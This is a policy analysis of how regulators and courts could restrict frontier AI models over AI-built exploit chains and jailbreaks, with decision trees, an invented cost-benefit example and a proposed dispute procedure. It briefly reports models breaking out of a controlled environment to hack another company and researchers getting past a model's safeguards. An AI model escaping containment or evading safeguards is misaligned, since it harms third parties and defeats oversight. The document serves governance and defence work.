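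The White House has since added more voluntary arrangements. In September, six companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a commitment to internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In October, the president announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) points out that the task force does not include CISA, although the June executive order gave CISA a role in both the benchmark and the clearinghouse. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The auditors may produce useful evidence, but nobody has announced what findings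 would lead to a restriction.

The European Commission has stronger powers. The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. They must test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and fine developers. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

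A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives developers one way to comply. Signatories must always assess the risk of large-scale cyberattacks, including whether a model could automate finding flaws and writing exploits, and must define in advance what level of risk they would not accept. The deadline for a first report of a serious incident is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A chain that has only ever run in a laboratory is not a serious incident, but it could still lead the Commission to request documents or test the model.

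California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) explains that the cyberattack part of this definition covers only a model acting with no meaningful human oversight. It does not apply if a person uses a model to build a browser chain and then robs a bank with it, however severe the chain is. New York's RAISE Act has a similar definition but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

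Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The duty applies only when reliable evidence shows that a malicious actor used the flaw without the system owner's permission. A manufacturer therefore has to report a flaw rated 5.0 that criminals are using, but not one rated 9.8 that nobody has attacked.

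| Rule | Applies to | Evidence that matters | Main consequence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, vetting | Model | Result on a classified cyber benchmark | Developer may offer early access | Framework complete since August |
| Executive Order 14409, clearinghouse | Product | A validated flaw | Coordinated patching | Operating as Gold Eagle |
| EU AI Act | Model | Systemic risk, shown by training compute, documents or tests | Required fixes, restriction or withdrawal | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
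| EU code of practice | Model | Developer's own risk limits, serious incidents | Developer's commitments | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Model | Catastrophic risk, critical safety incidents | Reports, and fines for violations | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Model | Much the same as California | Reports, and fines for violations | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Product | Malicious use of a flaw | Manufacturer's report | Reporting duty in force, most other duties from December 2027 |

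Only the EU AI Act gives an authority a standing power to take a model off the market because of the risk it poses. The US government had to use export law for the June 2026 order, and that law has no threshold specific to AI-built exploits.

### Bills that would add a power to block models

In early December, Congress was still considering several bills. Hashim and colleagues describe three similar ones, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR would require developers to get approval before every release of an advanced model. SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill's other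 measures would take effect only after 18 months.

The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) comes close to testing for added capability. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with a "cyber weapon", but only if the help "is not publicly available". This would exclude a model that gives attackers only what they could already get elsewhere. The wording leaves some doubt about whether help is "publicly available" if a rival company sells it to any paying customer without publishing it. The definition also requires a risk to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage, so a unique ability to build modest chains might not qualify.

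The FRONTIER Act treats incidents separately. Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists four kinds of incident, and three, including theft of a model's weights and loss of control, can be reportable before anyone is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill's July text, welcomed this but objected that the government would see much but could still act only on large events.

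The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (Office of Rep. Moran, 2026) has a lower threshold. Reportable matters include capabilities that could materially enable or speed up cyberattacks on important software. A confirmed AI-built chain is good evidence of such a capability, so a developer might have to report it before any attack.

Another bill followed OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken out of a controlled environment and hacked another company. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down a dangerous model or limit how fast customers can use it. Fines would reach $20 million per violation. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* adds that developers would have to preserve model weights and activity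 records for investigators.

Lawmakers also disagree about whether federal law should override state AI laws. According to Stan (2026), Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but override state AI laws. A coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate to keep stronger state laws and require independent evaluation. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws.

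Until Congress passes legislation, a developer can't know in advance what evidence will lead to a restriction. The five senators who questioned the settlement in August also complained about "opaque standards" for judging a model's security risk, according to Office of Sen. Warner (2026). In their letter, published by the U.S. Senate, they asked which agencies and officials evaluate the risk and decide on release, export and customer access. The House members who wrote to Lutnick in June had asked for the criteria for restoring access after the government removes it, as Office of Rep. Liccardo reports. The Center for American Progress argues that the voluntary framework and the export order together amount to a licensing system, although the executive order expressly disclaims one. That slightly overstates the case, since a licensing system normally has published criteria.

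### How SSVC turns evidence into an action

Defenders have a similar problem with flaws, because they cannot tell from a score what to do. Researchers at CERT/CC developed SSVC, which replaces the score with a decision tree. An analyst answers a few questions about a flaw, and each combination of answers leads to an action. CISA's version for US government bodies and critical infrastructure has four decision points.

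| Decision point | What the analyst decides | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Whether attackers are using the flaw | None, public proof of concept, active |
| Automatable | Whether attackers can automate the steps from finding targets to exploiting them | No, yes |
| Technical impact | How much control of the software an attacker gains | Partial, total |
| Mission and well-being | How far essential services and the public's welfare would suffer | Low, medium, high |

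Each of the 36 combinations leads to one of four outcomes. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means also watching it more closely. "Attend" means telling supervisors and fixing the flaw sooner than usual. "Act" means involving the organisation's leaders and fixing the flaw as soon as possible.

The tree can rank flaws very differently from CVSS. The entry flaw in the SharePoint attacks of 2025 has a CVSS score of only 6.5. During the attacks, an agency that depended on SharePoint for essential work would have answered active exploitation, partial impact and high effect on the mission. If the agency also judged that attackers could automate the attack, the outcome would have been Act.

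In CISA's decision tree, a flaw reaches Act only if attackers are already using it. A working exploit that anyone can download leads to Attend at most. The tree counts only published exploits, so an AI-built chain that its finder has kept private scores "none", the same as a flaw nobody has exploited. That makes sense for a team choosing among thousands of patches, but a government deciding whether to act against a model needs a way to count a working, unpublished chain.

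### A tree for models

The tree below is an illustration. No government uses it, and nobody has tested it on real cases. It keeps SSVC's method but changes the decision points, because the action falls on the model and not on the flawed software. An official would answer four questions:

1. Has someone other than the finder confirmed that the chain works from end to end?
2. Does the model add capability, compared with the other tools attackers can get?
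3. Is the technique broad and repeatable, so that it works on unrelated targets and in most attempts?
4. Are attackers using the technique?

| Confirmed | Adds capability | Broad and repeatable | In use | Outcome for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any answer | Any answer | Any answer | Request data |
| Yes | Not yet known | Any answer | Any answer | Request data and test, with a short limit on access if waiting is dangerous |
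| Yes | No | Any answer | Any answer | No restriction |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Require a fix by an agreed date |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Require a fix at once and close the accounts involved |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Limit access until a fix works |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspend, unless a limit would stop the attacks |

The software's maintainer should learn of each flaw as soon as testers confirm it, even if the official takes no action against the model. CVSS, EPSS and SSVC help decide how urgently to repair the flaw. The decision tree for models does not use the severity score, so a critical chain that several older models can also build leads to urgent patching but no restriction on the model.

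The questions are in this order partly because of how long they take to answer. With a good evidence file, a tester may need a day or two to confirm a chain, while a fair comparison of several models takes longer. An official who starts with the comparison could spend a week measuring how well different models find a flaw that does not exist, like those in the invented SQLite advisories.

The yes-or-no answers depend on some hard judgements. "Broad and repeatable" might mean that the technique works on at least five unrelated programs and in more than half of attempts, but another authority could reasonably choose ten programs or a third of attempts. An authority should publish its numbers before a case arises, because if it sets them afterwards, it can pick the ones that justify what it has already done.

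The tree also assumes that attackers can reach the model, but they could not reach the unreleased model behind Anthropic's October chains. A government could still request data about such a model and ask how the company protects the weights and controls use by its staff.

The outcomes form a ladder of four measures, from the least disruptive to the most.

| Measure | What it involves | A real or proposed example | When it should end |
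|---|---|---|---|
| Request data | The developer hands over the evidence file, test records and relevant logs | The European Commission's power to demand documents | When the official can answer the tree's questions |
| Require a fix | The developer adds a filter, watches for the technique or closes accounts by a deadline | The filter Anthropic trained for Fable 5 | When independent testers confirm that the fix works |
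| Limit access | Only verified customers keep the model, or everyone loses certain functions or speed | The list of approved organisations for Mythos 5 | When the fix works, or tests show no added capability |
| Suspend | Nobody outside the developer can use the model | The effect of the June 2026 order | On a fixed date, unless the authority renews it with reasons |

Moving from requiring a fix to limiting access is a smaller step than it looks, because a fix such as a new filter also takes something away from honest users, as Fable 5's did. Suspending the model is a much larger step, because it cuts off the people using the model to repair software, while a good limit lets verified defenders keep using it.

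### A decision with invented figures

The tree leaves out the cost of each measure. An expected-cost calculation can include it, but the result is only as good as the estimates used. All the figures in this example are invented.

Suppose officials learn of a jailbreak for a popular model. They estimate a 10% chance that attackers will use it in the next 30 days to cause $5 billion in harm, so the expected harm is $500 million. Suspending the model for 30 days would avert half of that harm, because some attackers already have what they need. The suspension would cost $285 million: $200 million in lost work for customers and the developer, and $85 million in damage from flaws that defenders could not fix in time. Limiting the model to verified customers for the same period would avert 40% of the harm and cost $40 million.

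| | Limit access | Suspend |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm averted | 0.10 × $5 billion × 0.40 = $200 million | 0.10 × $5 billion × 0.50 = $250 million |
| Cost | $40 million | $285 million |
| Net benefit | $160 million | −$35 million |

The suspension averts more harm but leaves everyone worse off than doing nothing. If the officials had left out the $85 million that defenders lose, they would have calculated a net benefit of $50 million and might have suspended the model.

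The 10% is the weakest number, since nobody has published a rate at which attackers use chains like this one. It therefore helps to calculate how high the chance must be for each measure to be worthwhile:

- The limit is better than doing nothing if the chance is above 2% ($40 million ÷ $2 billion).
- The suspension is better than doing nothing if the chance is above 11.4% ($285 million ÷ $2.5 billion).
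- The suspension is better than the limit if the chance is above 49% (the extra $245 million in cost ÷ the extra $500 million in harm it would avert).

Officials are most likely to go wrong between 11.4% and 49%. At 12%, a suspension has a net benefit of $15 million, so an official who compares it only with doing nothing would approve it, even though the limit has a net benefit of $200 million.

These results assume that attackers who lose the model do not replace it. If a similar model is available, some will switch, and the harm they do with it should not count as averted.

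| Share of averted attacks that go ahead with another model | Net benefit of the limit | Net benefit of the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| None | $160 million | −$35 million |
| 50% | $60 million | −$160 million |
| 80% | $0 | −$235 million |
| 90% | −$20 million | −$260 million |

If more than 80% of the attacks would go ahead anyway, even the limit is a mistake. The comparison with open-weight models therefore affects the decision more than any plausible correction to the flaws' severity scores.

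Officials can also test before deciding. Suppose the 10% chance of harm is an average of two possibilities. There is a one-in-eight chance that the jailbreak is broad, with an 80% chance of causing the $5 billion harm. Otherwise, it is narrow and harmless. Two days of testing would show which is true. If the jailbreak is broad, the expected harm is $4 billion, and suspension becomes the best measure, with a net benefit of $1.715 billion over 30 days, compared with $1.56 billion for the limit.

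Attackers may act during the two days of testing. The table compares five plans, assuming that losses build up evenly over the 30 days. After the tests, officials suspend the model for the remaining 28 days if the jailbreak is broad and lift any measure if it is narrow.

| Plan | Danger spread evenly over 30 days | 40% of the danger in the first two days |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend for 30 days without testing | −$35 million | −$35 million |
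| Limit for 30 days without testing | $160 million | $160 million |
| Test with no measure, then decide | $200 million | $117 million |
| Limit during the tests, then decide | $211 million | $194 million |
| Suspend during the tests, then decide | $198 million | $198 million |

If the danger is spread evenly over time, testing first is better than either measure alone, and adding a limit during the tests is better still. If the jailbreak is already public and much of the danger comes early, testing with no measure in place is worse than the simple limit. A two-day suspension is then the best plan by a small margin, because it costs only $19 million.

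Tests can also miss broad jailbreaks. If they miss one in five, the value of testing with no measure in place falls from $200 million to $160 million in the evenly spread case, which is no better than limiting access for the whole month. Testing while limiting access is still worth $171 million.

The calculation ignores who bears the costs. The developer and its customers pay for a suspension, while the victims of an attack may have no connection to either. It also treats a guaranteed loss of $500 million as equal to a 10% chance of losing $5 billion, and many governments would pay extra to avoid the larger loss.

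### Acting early because the harm is irreversible

People who favour acting early point out that a mistaken restriction can end within days, but nobody can recall an exploit once criminals have it. The coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that companies have not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models, which is another reason not to wait for complete evidence. If companies lose by releasing the evidence they hold, an official who waits for proof may wait too long.

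The worked example supports this view for very large harms. At a 10% chance, a suspension is better than the limit when the possible harm exceeds $24.5 billion. A chain that could shut down a national payment system might cause that much.

The main weakness of the view is that a restriction can also do irreversible harm. If a hospital loses its tool for finding flaws and criminals break in through one it would have patched, lifting the suspension doesn't undo the attack. Acting on early reports also means acting on false ones. The view is much easier to defend for measures that expire automatically after two or three days than for an open-ended order, because a short measure provides most of the protection while testers find out whether the danger is real.

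### Waiting for added capability because defenders lose tools

Others think a government should not act against a model until someone shows that it gives attackers a new ability, because taking away one they can get elsewhere hurts only the people who comply. Even the June executive order treats advanced models partly as defensive tools, since it directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to them where appropriate.

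Defenders can lose tools even without an order. Disclose.io argues that a legal duty to reduce cyberattack risk gives developers one more reason to refuse ambiguous security requests. Most of the state bills give developers no reason to check whether the user has permission to test the system. Disclose.io presents its argument as an inference, and developers were already refusing such requests before the bills existed. Connecticut's law reduces the problem by counting only unauthorised access as a cyberattack. None of the ten bills Disclose.io examined protects authorised research that uses a frontier model.

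The comparison takes time and evidence. The developer has the model, the logs and the most experience with it, so the first comparison will often come from a company that wants to keep selling the model. A government that waits for a better comparison leaves the model in use, and in the worked example that delay is harmful when much of the danger comes early. Governments can shorten the wait by preparing. If CAISI kept a set of unpublished flaws and up-to-date results for the main open-weight models, it could test the new model on the same flaws and compare the results in a day or two.

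Added capability is the best test of whether a restriction will do any good. But officials should not have to show it before they request data or impose a brief limit, because they often need those measures to find out whether the model adds capability.

### Ignoring flaws and regulating by capability tests

A regulator could disregard individual flaws and give every model the same test. The flaws that reach an official depend on where users point a model and on who reports what it finds. A standard test removes both influences and produces evidence before release, when a restriction takes nothing away from existing users. The benchmark in the June executive order follows this approach. Senators Cantwell and Rounds have asked the administration to go further, with compulsory safety standards and independent testing, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government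 around AI safety, security* (2026). Under SAFE, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the December bills, government evaluators would test models even before companies used them internally.

A test measures only what its designers thought to include. Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, despite the testing beforehand. Better software around a model can also give it abilities that it lacked in the test. A chain that a model has built against real, fully defended software is direct evidence of what the model can do, and it should count even if the model scored below a threshold a month earlier.

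Tests go out of date quickly, as OpenAI's rapid progress on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network showed. Every new release may soon meet a threshold that once separated dangerous models from ordinary ones. If the benchmark is secret, outsiders can't tell when this has happened.

Regular capability tests are still a better basis for general rules than a stream of vulnerability reports. The reports are most useful between tests, as a reason to test again. If a chain is well beyond what a model's test results predicted, the evaluators should find out what they missed before relying on the old results.

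### Acting only on observed misuse

The strictest threshold is evidence that attackers are using the model to cause harm. Such evidence is hard to dismiss as speculation, and requiring it avoids restricting a product over attacks that may never happen. Rules for software flaws already use a similar threshold, including the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty, the KEV catalogue and the Act outcome in CISA's decision tree. This is sensible because attackers use only a small share of publicly disclosed flaws.

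Misuse of a model is harder to detect than an attack on a known flaw. Such an attack leaves traces on the victim's network that investigators can match to the flaw, but an exploit written with a model may look exactly like one written by hand. Usually only the developer's logs can connect the attack to the model, and no developer has logs if attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers. If no misuse has been observed, the reason may therefore be that nobody could detect it.

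The harm thresholds in the state laws make the delay worse. If officials could act only after 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, they would be responding to a disaster they were supposed to prevent. A much lower threshold, such as one confirmed break-in, would be more useful, but the first victim might still be a hospital, and other attackers could copy the technique before investigators identified the model.

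Observed misuse justifies quick action even when the other answers in the tree are uncertain. Suppose logs show that criminals have used a technique against three companies, but testers haven't finished comparing the model with others. An official can already require the developer to close the criminals' accounts and block the technique, because this would barely affect honest users. Suspending the model should still depend on whether it gives attackers capability they would otherwise lack. If the criminals could continue with a model they have already downloaded, suspending the first one would not protect other companies.

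## Settling disputes over severity between developers and authorities

A developer and a government can argue about a restriction for weeks while each disputes a different point, as Anthropic and the administration did in June 2026. The two sides first need to identify what they disagree about, because that determines who can settle the dispute.

### Four kinds of dispute

| What the two sides disagree about | What can settle it |
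|---|---|
| Whether the chain works | A tester runs it |
| How severe it is | Scorers rate it, after agreeing on a scoring system and how to read its definitions |
| Whether the model adds capability | Testers compare models, after both sides agree on the models and the budget |
| How much risk is acceptable | Lawmakers or officials decide, and courts check that they had the power to |

Testing works best for the first kind. It can also settle most disputes about added capability, but only if the two sides agree on the comparison first. Otherwise, the losing side can say that the testers chose the wrong models or gave them too few attempts.

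Severity depends on both facts and definitions. Two scorers can watch the same exploit run and still disagree about whether it crossed a security boundary. A ruling on what counts as a boundary would help resolve the disagreement, whereas running the exploit again would not.

No test can show how much risk a country should accept. Developers and authorities may also disagree about whether to judge a model by what it adds to the capabilities already available. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) contrasts two approaches. A government could restrict a model only if it gives adversaries something they can't get elsewhere, or it could restrict any model with a sensitive capability, even if rival models have it too. Anthropic's comparison with eight other models is a strong defence under the first approach but irrelevant under the second.

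Hoefer points out that the second approach is much easier to administer because officials don't need to know what every other model can do. An agency without enough technical staff may therefore adopt it by default. No published standard connects CAISI's findings to particular restrictions, so developers and authorities can agree on every test result and still disagree about which restrictions should follow.

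### How the CVE Program handles disputes

Under the CVE Program's (2022) dispute policy, anyone with a valid argument can object that a CVE record is inaccurate, that it lacks the information needed to reproduce the flaw, or that the flaw isn't a vulnerability.

The objector sends written reasons to the organisation responsible for the record, which has three business days to acknowledge them and normally five more to decide. An objector who disagrees with the decision can appeal to the organisation's supervising body, called a Root, and then to a Top-Level Root such as MITRE. The Council of Roots may take the case after that, and its decision is final. If an objection is valid but the responsible organisation won't change the record, the programme adds a "disputed" tag and explains why.

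The CVE Program revised the policy in July 2025, so the deadlines may have changed. *CVE Announce* (2025) reports that many people found the old process opaque and compared it to a "black box".

Disputes are rare. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026) counted 40,480 CVE records for 2025, of which 120 were tagged as disputed in early January 2026. The CVE programme had rejected another 18 after a dispute. For 2024 the figures were 105 and 82, so a disputed record from that year was much more likely to be rejected than one from 2025. The author, who sits on the CVE Board, suggests that most records may be basically sound, or that disputing a record may be too much trouble for most people.

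The CVE Board (2026) minutes for 7 January describe a dispute without naming those involved. A researcher had reported a flaw to a vendor that issues its own CVEs, but the vendor did not consider it a vulnerability. A second organisation that issues CVEs sided with the researcher and complained to MITRE, which put the two organisations in touch. The vendor asked for more time to work with the researcher and the software's maintainer. The second organisation eventually published a CVE record itself.

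The researcher got a public record, but the minutes don't show whether the vendor changed its mind. Part of the problem was a misunderstanding about a 72-hour deadline for assigning a CVE, which starts only after someone decides that the flaw is a vulnerability. Board members also complained that the programme handles disputes through long email threads, which makes cases slow and hard to track.

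Some disputes start before a CVE exists. bagder, posting for the curl team, reported that MITRE had opened the procedure because someone wanted a CVE for a flaw the team thought did not deserve one. According to MITRE, disputes are more common after publication, often because the supplier has no security process or communication has failed.

The CVE Board has also discussed whether a group with several perspectives should make the final decision in disputes that are never resolved. Other participants preferred to keep showing both views in the record and let readers judge. Showing both views is reasonable for a database, because each reader can decide separately whether to patch.

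### Conflicting official scores

The dispute process deals with whether a record is correct, but a correct record can still have two severity scores. The NVD often publishes its own CVSS score beside the supplier's, and neither automatically overrides the other. A customer who sees 8.1 from the supplier and 9.8 from the NVD may assume that one of them made a serious mistake.

Comparing the vectors usually shows a smaller disagreement than comparing the scores. In CVSS 3.1, a remote attack that needs no privileges or user interaction and gives full control scores 9.8 if its complexity is low and 8.1 if it is high. A developer and an authority who differ only on complexity agree on the other seven base metrics. They need only decide whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. A tester can investigate this by running the exploit repeatedly against a normal installation.

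Officials should never settle a conflict between the two scores by averaging them or automatically choosing the higher one. The supplier knows the software better but has a reason to understate the flaw's severity. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has no stake in the product, but its analysts may have only a short public description to work from, and in the SQLite case it listed nonexistent flaws as critical.

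Since 1988, CERT/CC has taken reports, told every affected supplier, and arranged a period of secrecy while they prepare fixes, after which it publishes an advisory. It can't force a supplier to accept a score, but it can keep the supplier from suppressing the finding indefinitely, as Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper explain in their article on jailbreak disclosure.

### What does not carry over to models

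Outsiders can usually obtain the disputed version of a program and test it, but a hosted model runs on the developer's computers, where the developer can change its filters overnight. During the June dispute, outsiders could not run Fable 5 at all. The evidence needed to challenge a restriction can therefore become unavailable on the day the restriction starts.

A model also has no equivalent of the "disputed" tag on a CVE record. Two scores can stay on a CVE record for years without stopping anyone from using the software. Customers either have access to a model or they don't, so either the developer or the authority has its preferred outcome while the dispute continues.

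There is also no settled way to appeal a severity grade for a flaw in a model. Gleave and Barton-Cooper report that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models, often using rubrics that researchers can't see. OpenAI and Anthropic require researchers to sign confidentiality agreements for their bug bounties on jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so a researcher who disagrees with a grade can't take the finding to another expert without permission. But Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no such agreement, and researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with the company.

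Some developers don't reply to reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply.

### The routes open to a developer

A developer that objects to a restriction has several options, but none combines speed, independence and binding force. The testing times in this table are estimates.

| Route | Speed | Access to secret evidence | Independence | Power to bind |
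|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | 18 days in June 2026 | Each side shows what it chooses | None | Only what both sides agree |
| Testing with CAISI | Days to weeks | What other US agencies share | Weak, as it belongs to the Commerce Department | None |
| Testing with the UK AI Security Institute | Days to weeks | What the developer or US government shares | Separate from both, but relies on developers for access | None |
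| EU scientific panel | Weeks to months | Developers' documents, through the Commission | Members must be independent of developers | None, but the Commission can act on its alerts |
| EU courts | Often more than a year, less for interim relief | Judges can see confidential material | Strong | Can annul a Commission decision |
| US courts | About a month for a first injunction, six months or more for a judgment | Judges can read classified material in private | Strong | Strong, but very limited for export controls |

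Negotiation was the quickest way to settle the dispute in June, but the result depended on what each side could offer or threaten. Most of the terms Anthropic accepted had little to do with the reported jailbreak, and a smaller company might have had less to offer.

Joint testing is better for disputes about facts. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations and has agreements with five large developers. But the Commerce Secretary, who signed the June order, can fire CAISI's leaders at will, so disagreeing with the order would have meant staff contradicting their own boss. The UK institute doesn't answer to the Secretary, but a US official can ignore its findings.

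Under the EU AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then investigate, and must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before it imposes a measure. The developer has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the measure, and can ask the court to suspend it in the meantime. Developers therefore have better procedural protection than Anthropic had in June, but the panel can't hear an appeal against a US order.

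### How far US courts can review an export order

Anthropic's other dispute with the US government shows what courts can do when the law allows ordinary review. In early 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to a brief by Anthropic (2026), the government used two statutes, which led to separate cases in California and Washington.

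The court for the Northern District of California blocked one designation on 26 March, within a month of the government's first announcement, and issued its full ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), on 27 August. The judge found that the government's only justification for its three actions was a four-page memo written after two of them. The government had also retreated from its main argument, that Anthropic had backdoor access to its models inside military systems. The judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a fair process before acting.

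Anthropic lost the Washington case. In April, the appeals court refused to pause the second designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). It upheld the designation on 25 September (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)), with one of the three judges dissenting (the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026)). A company can therefore win in one court and lose in another over much the same events, and wait about half a year for each answer.

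Export controls are harder to challenge than either designation. The U.S. Code exempts most decisions under the export-control law from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally lets courts strike down arbitrary agency decisions. An agency that restricts a model this way doesn't have to consult the public first, and a court can't overturn the order just because the evidence was weak.

The remaining option is to claim that the agency acted entirely outside its powers, which is difficult to prove. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (Katsas, 2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on an export blacklist. The court said the company had to show that the agency had plainly broken a clear and specific command in the statute. An ordinary mistake of law or fact would not be enough, and judges give the government extra deference on national security. Katsas repeated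 an earlier court's description of such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a last attempt that is unlikely to succeed. The court ruled against the company two years after the government had listed it, and that ruling was only on a request for temporary relief.

A developer would have some good arguments against the use of existing export controls to restrict access to a model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a customer who sends a prompt to a model never receives its weights or code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. The department's June letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in a few named countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that the House passed a bill in January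 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers doubted whether existing law covered it.

These arguments might win under ordinary review, but several depend on the department's own regulations, and Katsas doubted that breaking a regulation is enough. Rozenshtein, who filed a brief on Anthropic's side in the Pentagon case, still considers the legal basis for the June order plausible, which may be all the government needs.

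A developer could also bring a constitutional claim, since US courts are reluctant to assume that Congress has barred such claims. A developer that could show retaliation or an unfair process might do better than the textile company. But a judge could rule for the developer without deciding how severe the jailbreak was.

No court ruled on the June order. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a judge to cancel it (The Next Web, 2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that the company dropped the case once access returned. A government can therefore restrict a model for a few weeks and lift the order before any judge decides whether it was lawful.

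### A procedure that could settle the technical questions

The procedure below is designed to finish within 30 days. No government uses it, though parts of it come from proposals made since June. An authority would need to set up the pool of experts and the list of comparison models before a case arose.

1. **Written grounds, day 0.** The authority gives the developer a document naming the technique, the flaws and the harm it fears. The document also says which of the four kinds of dispute the authority expects and what test result would change its mind. In June, according to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern.
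2. **An interim measure, day 0.** If waiting is dangerous, the authority can limit access for 72 hours. The measure lapses unless the authority renews it with written reasons, and no renewal can run past day 30.
3. **A sealed evidence file, day 1.** Each side gives its evidence to an independent chair and publishes a hash of it, as Anthropic does for its unpatched findings. Neither side can then quietly change its evidence after seeing the results.
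4. **Comparison models, day 2.** The two sides choose from the existing list, and agree on the budget, the number of attempts and what counts as success. If they can't agree by the end of the day, the chair decides.
5. **Tests, days 3 to 12.** An outside laboratory runs the chain and the comparison, with copies of the model that the developer must keep available even if the public has lost access. Both sides receive the full logs.
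6. **Blind scoring, days 13 to 20.** Five experts score the results separately, without knowing which model produced which output or what the others think. They then read each other's reasons and may revise their scores.
7. **A written decision, by day 30.** The authority can still restrict the model if the experts found little added capability, but it has to accept their factual findings and explain why it considers the remaining risk unacceptable. If it misses the deadline, the measure ends.
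8. **A published summary, within a week of the decision.** It includes every score, the reasons for any split and the experts' financial interests. The full file follows once maintainers have patched the flaws.

To choose the five experts, the chair could draw nine names at random from the pool and let each side remove two. This would let each side exclude the people it distrusts most without letting either side choose the panel.

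The experts should also publish hashes of their first scores, so that nobody can claim they copied each other. Each expert should add a long random string to the score before hashing it, and reveal both at the end. Without the string, anyone could discover the score by hashing all 101 possible CVSS scores from 0.0 to 10.0.

### When five scorers disagree

Suppose five experts use CVSS 3.1 to score a browser vulnerability chain. They agree that the attack works over a network, needs no privileges, requires the victim to open a page and has the highest possible impact. They disagree about the attack's complexity and whether it changes Scope.

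| Expert | Attack Complexity | Scope | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | Unchanged | 8.8 | High |
| B | Low | Unchanged | 8.8 | High |
| C | Low | Changed | 9.6 | Critical |
| D | Low | Changed | 9.6 | Critical |
| E | High | Changed | 8.3 | High |

The result depends on how the chair combines the scores. The median is 8.8, which is in the high band, as are three of the five experts' scores. The mean is 9.02, which is just inside the critical band, although no expert gave that score. If the chair instead takes a vote on each metric, four experts choose low complexity and three choose changed Scope, which together give 9.6, also critical.

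A chair who wants a particular answer could therefore pick the method that produces it. The authority should fix the method in advance, and the median is a sensible choice because one extreme score can't move it far. The summary should still include all five scores and explain the split. For this chain it could read: "The median score was 8.8 (high), and scores ranged from 8.3 to 9.6. Three experts rated the chain high and two critical. They disagreed mainly about whether the browser's sandbox is a separate security boundary."

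That explanation is more useful to an official than the median. The disagreement over Scope is about a definition, so the chair can ask someone who knows the browser's design and apply the answer to all five scores. If Scope is Changed, A and B move to 9.6 and the median becomes 9.6. If it is Unchanged, C and D move to 8.8 and E to 7.5, and the median stays at 8.8.

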